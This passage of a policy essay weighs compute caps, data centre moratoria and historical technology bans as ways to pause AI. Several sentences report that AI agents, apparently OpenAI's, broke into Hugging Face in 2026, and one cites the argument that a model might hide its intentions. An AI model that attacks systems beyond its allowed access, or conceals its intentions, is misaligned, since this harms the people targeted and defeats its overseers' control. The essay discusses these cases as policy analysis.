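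Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments could enforce a cap. One of the eight works for the campaign group PauseAI. They combine three kinds of control:

1. Changes to the chips themselves. A chip might need a fresh digital licence at regular intervals to go on working, or might exchange data at full speed only with a small fixed group of other chips, which would make large training runs impractical.
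2. Tracking. Manufacturers would enter each chip in a global register, sellers would check the identity of buyers, and inspectors would confirm where the chips were.
3. Law. Governments would limit how many chips companies could make, and control exports.

Inspectors would then compare the register with what they found in data centres, and examine computing logs much as tax inspectors examine accounts. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these mechanisms, especially the changes to hardware, aren't ready to use. Companies have already sold millions of chips without those changes.

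### Concealment and better methods

The lower the cap, the easier it is to hide a training run that exceeds it. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. They would need about ten months for 10²⁵ and a month to exceed Miotti's cap of 10²⁴. They would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so they could fit unnoticed into an ordinary industrial building.

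It is also possible to get hold of the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. A register of every chip would make smuggling harder, but the smugglers' success shows how much a government can miss without one.

Algorithmic progress would force regulators to keep lowering the cap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep capabilities constant. After ten years it would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁰, which a single high-end gaming graphics card could perform in about two months, and no inspector could enforce a cap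 that low. These figures are pessimistic, because progress would probably slow during a pause.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than earlier models needed. This would keep the cap up to date with published research, but it would not catch a company that kept a better method secret. A very long pause would therefore probably need something stronger than a cap, such as the plan to stop making training chips, or restrictions on the research.

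### The incentive to defect

Anthropic admitted in June 2026 that even a well-designed agreement would tempt its members to cheat. Laboratories would probably have to check on one another, according to the Los Angeles Times. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to catch cheating, but each would also learn a good deal about the others' methods.

The strength of the temptation depends on the probability of getting caught. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully, loses L if others catch it, and expects to be caught with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

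p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats if the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority would see a very large gain and be hard to deter. But a government that expected to lose control of whatever it built would see no gain, and might keep the agreement without any inspections. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

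An agreement to limit growth would be easier to monitor than to enforce. A country could hardly hide a booming economy, because other countries can track its trade and ships and see the lights of its cities from space. But its voters would benefit immediately, and there would be no particular building to inspect or machine to switch off, so other countries could do little except impose sanctions. If Barnett is right that AI will come to drive most growth, an AI pause would also become harder to enforce, because a country that cheated would get richer immediately as well as more powerful. In that case, a pause would be much easier to agree on and keep while AI's contribution to growth is still small.

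## Halting data centre construction

A halt to data centre construction falls between an AI pause and a general economic slowdown. It targets one industry, but it limits physical expansion, as many critics of growth want to do. It restricts the buildings and machines a company can add, while a compute cap restricts the size of the models the company trains. American voters and local officials have supported this kind of moratorium far more readily than any other aimed at AI.

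### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate in March 2026, and Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June. If it became law, nobody in the United States could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one, while the moratorium lasted. Companies could still train, release and run models in the data centres they already have.

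Under the bill, a site of any size counts as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale", so a court might have to decide whether a university's cluster of chips qualifies. A site that does no AI work also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (MW), about as much as 20,000 American homes, and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. That description fits El Capitan, a government supercomputer in California that simulates nuclear weapons.

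The halt would last until Congress passed laws that ended it expressly and ensured that:

1. the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
2. workers share in the gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them;
3. new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities agree.

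Only the third condition is about data centres. The others concern AI products and the economy, and the sponsors are using the industry's wish to build data centres as leverage to get those conditions met. The economist Daniel Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, calls the moratorium an open-ended ban in practice, because Congress would have to agree on everything from labour policy to the meaning of safe AI. He has a point, since no government knows how to prevent AI from displacing workers. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

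The bill would also prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. Probably no country has such laws today, so the clause would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. It is less clear whether the ban would cover chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in France. American export rules already cover some foreign-made chips, and the ban's reach would depend largely on how far the Commerce Department extended them.

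Both versions of the bill were still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and *US HB9442* (2026). On 17 November, two weeks after the Democrats won Congress, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the committee that decides how bills reach the House floor. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses with the old Congress, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. If the new Congress passed it, Trump could still veto it.

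### State and local halts

On 14 July, New York imposed the first statewide halt. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, describe it as a pause of up to a year on permits for data centres that draw 50 MW or more, to give the state time to write rules. They note that local officials elsewhere can build on guidelines that Cuyahoga County in Ohio has already published. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it.

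The biggest test has been in Texas, which has almost 23% of planned American data centre capacity, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid and paused approvals until it was complete. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that developers had requested about 474 gigawatts of connections. That is more than five times the state's peak demand in 2023.

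Lacalle writes that the order applied only to projects of 75 MW or more. Data centres already on the grid kept running, and one that generated all its own power didn't need a connection. Abbott narrowed the gap for self-powered data centres on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to also halt data centre permits, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). These include air pollution permits, which a gas-fired plant normally needs.

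In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still being issued. The regulator suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Later that month the regulator resumed issuing permits because the grid operator had finished collecting information on community impacts, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The operator hadn't published its findings, which are due on 10 December. SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Hinojosa takes office in January and may halt approvals again.

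Most other halts are local and short. Mooresville in North Carolina adopted a 12-month pause in November, and 56 other municipalities in the state already had one, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). Denton in Texas chose 90 days. Moreno Valley in California chose 45 days, the initial limit under state law, while it considers a permanent ban. KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026) quotes a councilwoman who wants the rules in place before any developer applies. Such a ban may not survive in court. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that judges will reject almost any absolute ban as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use. This legal risk helps explain why councils prefer moratoria.

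More and longer halts are likely. In November, voters in 10 states approved nearly every local moratorium on the ballot. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 support bans or moratoria, according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large projects on her first day, and legislators there are discussing an 18-month moratorium. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a moratorium in July, said in KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) that she now worries that some of her new allies, who supported the state's largest project, may weaken the rules that follow the pause.

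### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Servers built for AI probably accounted for 15 to 25% of this, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of the world's electricity. AI's share of all energy, most of which isn't electricity, was below 0.1%.

The share has grown since. Nearly 6 GW of data centre capacity came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Running at full power all year, those data centres would use about 53 TWh, less than 0.2% of the world's electricity. In 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. An American halt that prevented all of that growth would have saved less than 1% of the world's electricity. The forecast may prove too low, because companies have since raised their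 spending plans, but the order of magnitude is probably right. The bill would do very little to reduce humanity's use of energy.

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but around a quarter of Virginia's. A halt to construction would not reduce this consumption, which might keep growing for several years. Ireland's grid operator has refused nearly all new data centre connections around Dublin since the early 2020s, yet data centres' share of Irish electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024 as sites with existing contracts used more power. The American bill is stricter than the Dublin restrictions because it also covers upgrades and sites under construction.

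It is also hard to know how much construction a halt would prevent. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 331 GW of disclosed American projects, with only about 40% of that capacity under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. *Why Pausing the Data Center Buildout Is the (Humanly) Intelligent Choice* (2026), an essay by the climate writer Bill McKibben reprinted by QOSHE, cites an estimate that developers request 5 to 10 times as many grid connections as they will use. A developer may apply in four or five places for one data centre. Projects also face delays without a halt. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers planned to finish 140 data centres with 16 GW of demand in 2026, and that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the projects to be delayed or cancelled. If the delayed or cancelled projects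 were of average size, a halt would have stopped about 8 to 11 GW of the 16 GW planned for that year.

### Bills and water

Data centres can raise other customers' bills by making the grid buy from more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Utilities may also spread the cost of new power lines and substations across all their customers. Researchers at Cornell University studied four large American grids from 2020 to 2025 and found that wholesale prices increased most where the grid was already stretched. Poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

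New demand doesn't always raise electricity prices. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that growing demand had recently tended to lower average retail prices in American states, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. A halt would therefore help customers most where power is scarce. It would prevent further increases but not reverse past ones, and customers might still have to pay for power lines intended for data centres that never opened.

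Governments can also protect customers without a halt. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, proposes making any data centre of 100 MW or more pay the full extra cost of supplying it, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Hawley would require data centres to supply their own power. That could keep the cost off household bills but increase pollution, because much of the new supply would burn gas. By mid-2026, developers were already planning 189 GW of gas power at data centres, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), though nobody knows how much they will build. Pausing grid connections alone can also increase gas use, as some Irish developers turned to on-site gas after the grid operator refused to connect them.

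The effect on water is also small nationally and sometimes large locally. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers. Lawrence Berkeley estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems draw. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much. But McKibben mentions a data centre in Pennsylvania that will use 40% of its town's spare water, and water was a major issue for Texan ranchers in the election. A halt would stop new projects from drawing on scarce supplies, but existing sites would continue to do so. A ban on upgrades could also delay the switch from evaporative cooling to closed loops, which use far less water.

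### Chips, training and use

There is no precedent for halting AI data centre construction on the scale of the United States, so the effect on chips has to be inferred from economic reasoning. Nvidia would lose most of its American orders and, because of the export clause, many of its foreign ones. New AI chips would become cheaper, or Nvidia would have TSMC make fewer. Memory for phones and laptops would probably get cheaper too, because AI data centres compete for it. But the chips already in data centres would become more valuable, because demand for AI would keep growing while the supply of computing power did not. Companies that rent out computing power could then charge more. State halts would hardly affect the price of new chips or of computing power as long as developers could build elsewhere.

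AI companies would have to divide a fixed stock of chips between training new models and serving customers. Progress would slow but not stop. At recent rates, effective compute doubles about three and a half times a year, twice from added computing power and one and a half times from better methods. With the hardware fixed, only better methods would increase effective compute, so an advance that now takes a year would take about two years and four months. The slowdown might be weaker at first, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training, and stronger later, because researchers would have fewer spare chips for testing new methods.

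Anyone worried about superintelligence would consider the delay from a construction halt substantial. A halt would also reduce the compute overhang, since companies could not fill data centres with chips while they waited. But OpenAI could still train the next frontier model at its existing site in Texas, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had all the computing power they needed.

Customers could still use existing models, though probably at higher prices and with tighter limits on free accounts. Ocasio-Cortez justifies the bill partly by citing AI-assisted surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes. Both are possible without new data centres, so the halt would reduce them only if it led Congress to pass laws against them.

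### McKibben's case and Jacobin's objection

McKibben argues for a pause because nobody knows how useful AI will be or whether it will earn back the money companies are spending on it. Meanwhile, developers are building gas turbines that will pollute the air for years. If the boom turns out to be a bubble, the country will have accepted that pollution for nothing. If people decide they do want the technology, he wants developers to bring new clean energy with them.

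He gives some weight to the view that language models may be near the limit of their abilities, but evidence since he wrote in February has gone against it. The rest of his argument still holds, because even a very useful technology doesn't have to run on gas, and waiting a year to find out how many of the requests are real could avoid building power plants nobody needs. This argument supports a pause on gas-powered sites, or a rule on clean energy, more strongly than it supports stopping data centres that run on new solar farms.

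*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium a tempting shortcut that uses familiar "not in my backyard" politics against problems it can't solve. It argues that the measure is meant to stop the concentration of wealth but would probably make it worse. The likely effect on prices supports this, because a halt would raise the value of the huge data centres that Google, Microsoft and Amazon already own and protect those companies from new competitors.

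Supporters can answer that the moratorium is a means to democratic control. The bill would let communities reject a data centre and would have the government review AI products, and the companies have little reason to accept either unless they need something in return. But companies that profit from scarcity would have less reason to settle quickly. New York's pause avoids part of this problem because it ends after a year at most, whatever the companies do.

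### Whether building would move

Local halts are the easiest to avoid. A developer that has applied in five places can build in another if one of them halts construction. Some councils have also adopted moratoriums when there were no projects to stop. Oregon City, Oregon, adopted a 120-day moratorium in November with no data centre applications pending, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Neil Osnato, an analyst the site interviewed, expects restrictions to move some projects without necessarily removing the demand behind them. An independent review for Colorado Springs found almost no national data on the effects of different regulations, so it is too early to measure how many American projects have moved.

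Asia provides better evidence. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Across the strait, the Malaysian state of Johor had almost no data centre capacity in 2021 but more than a gigawatt built or planned by 2024. Cheap land and power also attracted developers, so the pause doesn't explain all of this growth. Singapore ended its pause in 2022 and then allowed new capacity in small batches, which prevented a rush of delayed projects. An American government could do the same, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does not limit the pace of building after the halt ends.

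A national halt would be harder to escape than Singapore's because of the export clause. A company that moved to Malaysia or the Gulf would still need chips, and the best ones are American designs. Training is easier to move than most computing because the data centre can be thousands of kilometres from the users. The halt's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on how well the United States enforced the export ban, and smugglers have already got large numbers of chips past existing export controls.

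China is the harder case because it makes some of its own chips. Lacalle argues that the speed at which a country adds computing power matters more than how much it has. He puts America's share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. If the United States added no more, China would have to multiply its stock by about seven to catch up. That would take a little over two years at the 146% annual growth Lacalle quotes for Chinese AI computing capacity, or almost five years at 50%. The faster rate would be hard to sustain because, as Lacalle himself says, limited access to advanced chips holds China back, and an American construction halt would not give it more of them.

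Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares the bill to unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. The comparison goes too far, since American companies would keep all their existing data centres and could still train models that find and repair security flaws. But their lead would shrink every year the halt lasted, and the bill sets no end date.

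## How the governance literature has framed the choice

People who disagree about an AI pause often disagree first about what the problem is. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears biased policing software may each want AI companies to stop something different. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos to see how descriptions of the problem shape policy. One is about the danger of extinction and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. Another is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study AI independently of the big technology companies.

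Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each narrative presents AI's course as more or less settled, and so narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. They studied one text per group, so they could compare arguments but couldn't show that any of the texts had changed a law. Their word "inevitable" doesn't fit MIRI or DAIR well, since MIRI wants governments to stop frontier AI and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. But each text makes some policies look reasonable and others absurd. Andreessen, for example, writes that everything good is downstream of growth, so he sees a pause as harmful in itself.

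### Extinction, present harms and rival states

Barnett and Scher's research agenda lists four harms: loss of control, misuse, war, and a lasting bad political order. Before their worldwide Halt, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI on demand. Separating the Off Switch from the Halt makes political sense, because someone who doubts that AI will escape control may still want governments to be able to stop it. The AI employees' letter of July 2026 asked for much the same thing.

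They compare the Halt with other scenarios. In a "US National Project", the American government would race to build advanced AI and then control its development everywhere. They think this would carry high risks of losing control of AI, war and a bad political order. Under a "Threat of Sabotage", countries would hold back one another's AI by threatening to attack it, which they think would slow development but carry a high risk of war. They admit that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Their four harms don't include unfair credit decisions or badly paid data work, so their argument, if accepted, is a good reason to stop frontier AI but not to slow anything else.

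The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper published a critical reply within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Their reply, as published by DAIR (2023), asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

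The political scientist Wendy Wong makes a related argument based on human rights in *We, the Data* (2023). She calls data about people "sticky" because they record everyday behaviour and are very hard to remove, and she wants a human right to data literacy. A halt to training would not remove those data. People who see the problem this way tend to favour limits on particular uses. For example, many jurisdictions forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition, and Italy blocked ChatGPT on data protection grounds.

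This approach deals poorly with harms that have no victims yet. In 2023 Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into three years later. That attack had nothing to do with bias or labour practices, and transparency rules alone would not have prevented it. Mitchell's other complaint, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", has held up better.

A third group sees AI mainly as a contest between countries. Free Beacon argues that every government should assume it is permanently under cyberattack, so the harm to avoid is falling behind. It proposes helping American companies find and fix security flaws before anyone else exploits them. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, so a treaty against such tools would come too late. On this view, a pause is reasonable only if it binds the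 rival country at least as tightly.

Concern about rival states can also lead to support for a treaty. Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist whom Free Beacon was answering, shares that concern but wants Washington to negotiate joint safety principles with Beijing. He and Free Beacon disagree about whether the rival or the technology is the bigger threat. An American or Chinese lead in AI does not protect anyone from accidents at home, and no foreign government was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

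### Democratic control and the long view of progress

Critics of how markets steer technology object that people who will have to live with a system have no say in whether a company builds it. DAIR's research philosophy, as Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it, rejects market-driven values in favour of community leadership and a fairer distribution of resources. The remedy is a standing power to refuse, which needs no end date. The local votes against data centres in 2026 used that power, though mostly for limited periods.

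Some scholars of "responsible research and innovation", a European movement to give the public more influence over science, come closer to proposing a general slowdown. In 2016 Stevienna de Saille and Fabien Medvecky argued for "responsible stagnation", which they linked to a steady-state economy. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* warns that such ideas could halt technological progress. That seems unlikely so far, because the European Union has used responsible innovation mainly as a theme in its research funding.

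Democratic control settles who should decide but not what they should decide. A majority might vote for a dangerous system because they expected it to create jobs. Democratic control also has the same problem as Latouche's local democracy, because a town has no authority over a distant laboratory.

The broadest description treats AI as one stage in a centuries-long process. Bohdan Didenko, an engineer who works on deep learning, told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал that people have long regarded more knowledge, more automation and greater human powers as unconditional goods. He considers AI the end point of that process because it scales up intelligence, the tool people use to make all their other tools. He sees no obvious technical limit, but he thinks additional capability may at some point create more risk than benefit. A society that wanted to slow AI would then have to do more than pause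 laboratories. It would have to reconsider competition between states and companies, education, investment, and even the freedom of research.

Didenko's account explains why a pause would be under constant pressure, much as the post-growth argument does, but it doesn't identify a first step a government could take. Restricting the freedom of research would also be a serious loss, which he doesn't weigh. Latouche's moratorium on innovation is the closest thing to a policy that follows from this view.

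### An option that researchers rarely studied

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accused existential-risk researchers of hardly considering whether people could simply stop building dangerous technology. At the time, they worked at two of the field's main research centres, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. A later version appeared as a book chapter under the same title in 2024.

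Cremer and Kemp start from Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They call the outlook behind it the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope of surpassing human biology with the belief that people should maximise total wellbeing, most of which lies in the far future. Anyone who holds this outlook has to reject a permanent halt, whether or not it would work.

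Cremer and Kemp also found three practical reasons for neglecting the option of a halt. Some authors assume that if technological progress continues, people will eventually develop every important capability. Others think that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies, so somebody will almost certainly build them. Many effective altruists consider control too difficult to be worth the effort. In each case, Cremer and Kemp write, researchers recommend differential technological development instead of a halt. They ask why fine-tuning the speed of many connected technologies should be easier than banning a few. One of their examples is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the greatest existential risk but recommends research on making it safe rather than a moratorium.

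A 1976 convention banning hostile uses of weather modification has been cited as evidence that halts can work, on the grounds that it seems to have curtailed further research. The ban followed the Vietnam War, in which the United States seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. This is a weak precedent. The convention allows peaceful weather modification, which China practises on a large scale, and armies gave up little because cloud seeding has never been a dependable weapon.

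Cremer introduced the paper in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA stands for effective altruism). One commenter called the comparison with bans "egregious" and found it hard to believe that none of the paper's more than 20 reviewers could have made a case for differential development. The commenter didn't make one either, but a simple case is that a single government can speed up a vaccine by paying for it, whereas a ban works only if everyone capable of building the technology obeys. This answers Cremer and Kemp's question for only half of the policy, because delaying a dangerous technology needs the same cooperation as a ban.

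Another reader took the paper for an argument for degrowth. Others answered that it never mentions economic growth and is about stopping particular technologies, as cities have done with facial recognition. The paper gives some support to both readings, though the second fits its proposals better. Cremer and Kemp doubt that a future without industry would be abhorrent to everyone, to which one commenter responded that before industrialisation nearly half of all children died. But Cremer and Kemp also ask why people couldn't develop defences against asteroids without accepting every dangerous invention as well, which is an argument for choosing between technologies.

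One proposal is to let citizens' assemblies judge which risks are worth taking. Its proponents expect ordinary people to be more cautious than experts, and the votes on data centres in November 2026 fit that expectation. A critic pointed out that future generations can't vote, but assemblies are no worse in this respect than the expert committees they would replace.

The charge of neglect was fair in 2021 but is now outdated. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues for slow development until the existential risk from AI is negligible, for instance below 0.001% per century. Its reasoning, which resembles Bostrom's 2003 argument for delaying space settlement, shows that the techno-utopian approach can favour a very long pause, though never a permanent halt. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 research questions, many about how to bring about and enforce a halt.

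### Five precedents

Supporters of a pause often point out that people have stopped other technologies. The 2023 letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or more deadly. Opponents have their own examples, and both sides use the history of nuclear weapons.

| Precedent | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms | About seven months from July 1974 | Work resumed under safety rules |
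| Nuclear tests | All test explosions by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nearly three years from November 1958 | Testing resumed; a 1963 treaty allowed it only underground |
| Human cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby, in many countries | Since the late 1990s | The bans have no planned end |
| Gain-of-function research | US federal funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | About three years from October 2014 | Officials reviewed proposals individually; a new suspension began in 2025 |
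| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Since 1970 | Members made the treaty permanent in 1995 |

Many AI researchers would like to repeat the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from sources such as tumour viruses might escape and make people ill. A group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments, and apparently everyone did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, including the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

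The conditions were much easier than they are for AI. The biologists were few and mostly publicly funded, and Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976. They could also test whether a weakened strain survived, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is safe.

The most democratic episode came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents, most without scientific training, studied the matter. After about seven months, the city let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Laypeople can evidently judge a technical risk, at least when it is local.

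The first moratorium on nuclear testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. This is the closest historical parallel to a compute overhang, since Soviet weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium. The 1963 test ban treaty lasted partly because other countries could detect fallout from tests in the open air, whereas a secret AI training run produces no fallout. The treaty also allowed underground tests to continue, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled by 1986. A halt on releasing AI models would similarly allow developers to keep building them.

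The halt on human cloning has been the most durable. More than a quarter of a century after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. But few people want one and infertile couples have other treatments, whereas AI companies would be giving up a product with hundreds of millions of users. The related taboo on editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy has failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court sent him to prison. His violation directly affected a few children, but a single violation of an AI pause might affect everyone.

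Gain-of-function research resembles AI testing more than the other cases do. Virologists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to guard against it, much as AI companies test whether their models can hack. The American government stopped much of this research by withholding funding, though it exempted some projects and could not bind other countries. It cannot stop frontier AI development this way, because private investors fund that work.

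Free Beacon uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence against an AI treaty, because four countries have acquired nuclear weapons in addition to the original five. That count is a little unfair, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapons before it opened for signature in 1968. North Korea did join, then cheated and left. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Free Beacon gives most of the credit for this restraint to American promises to defend allies, which certainly mattered. Because the treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, it is a better model for stopping the spread of dangerous AI than for halting work at the frontier.

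### Short moratoria and lasting bans

Matthew Barnett feared that an AI pause would last too long, basing this on a distinction between moratoria that end quickly and those that become indefinite bans. He put recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of human embryos in the second. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that open-ended government restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

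He described three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, extend a temporary one, or set standards so strict that nobody could meet them. His example of an extended moratorium was Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. It began as a three-month measure and led to the closure of every reactor by 2023. The example is imperfect because Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only in 2010.

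The two groups also overlap more than Barnett suggests. The test moratorium collapsed two years before the treaty existed, so it did not lead directly to a treaty. The halt to gain-of-function funding ended, but President Trump ordered another in May 2025. Whether a moratorium ends seems to depend on whether anyone can meet its condition for ending and how much people want the activity back. Biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume their work and had a safeguard to offer, whereas hardly anyone is pressing to resume human cloning.

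Barnett argued that no company could prove a new model safe within six months, and perhaps not within decades, because a model might hide its intentions. A pause that required such proof would continue by default. But strong demand for AI would create pressure to lift it from the first day, and a government could give in before anyone had proved a model safe. An advocate who wants neither outcome needs a condition that researchers can test, or a fixed date on which legislators have to vote again.

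Barnett also thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require something like a global police state, because the temptation to cheat would be strong and governments haven't eliminated even tax havens. He said he would accept such a state if catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the evidence too abstract and noted how well GPT-4 behaved. The events of July 2026 are less abstract, but a break-in at one company doesn't come close to proving that catastrophe is imminent.

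### What the precedents can't show about a general slowdown

All five precedents concern single technologies, and they count against a claim the mathematician John von Neumann made in 1955. He wrote, as quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), that the parts of technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, inhibiting one would require eliminating all technological progress. Yet biology has advanced enormously while human cloning has stayed off limits, and people who want to halt AI alone can fairly cite that example.

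Von Neumann may still be right about the longer run. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the forbidden step of cloning a human keeps getting easier as the permitted science around it improves. AI is harder than cloning to separate from permitted work, because the chips that train models are also used for scientific computing and video games.

The precedents provide very little evidence about whether a general slowdown could work. When one activity is stopped, people have substitutes and can put the money and talent to other uses. A halt to growth or innovation as a whole would leave far fewer alternatives, so success with cloning is no reason to expect success there. But the precedents don't show that a general slowdown is impossible either, because nobody has tried one on a world scale. The nearest example may be Japan, whose rulers banned foreign travel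 and most foreign trade from the 1630s. Farming and crafts continued to develop at home. The policy lasted two centuries and ended after the United States, which had not restrained itself and had better weapons, sent warships in 1853.

These cases also do not refute the growth critics who say that a pause on AI alone won't last, because none of the halts threatened a large existing industry when they began. The list is biased towards success, because people remember the moratoria that took hold and forget most of the proposals that nobody followed.
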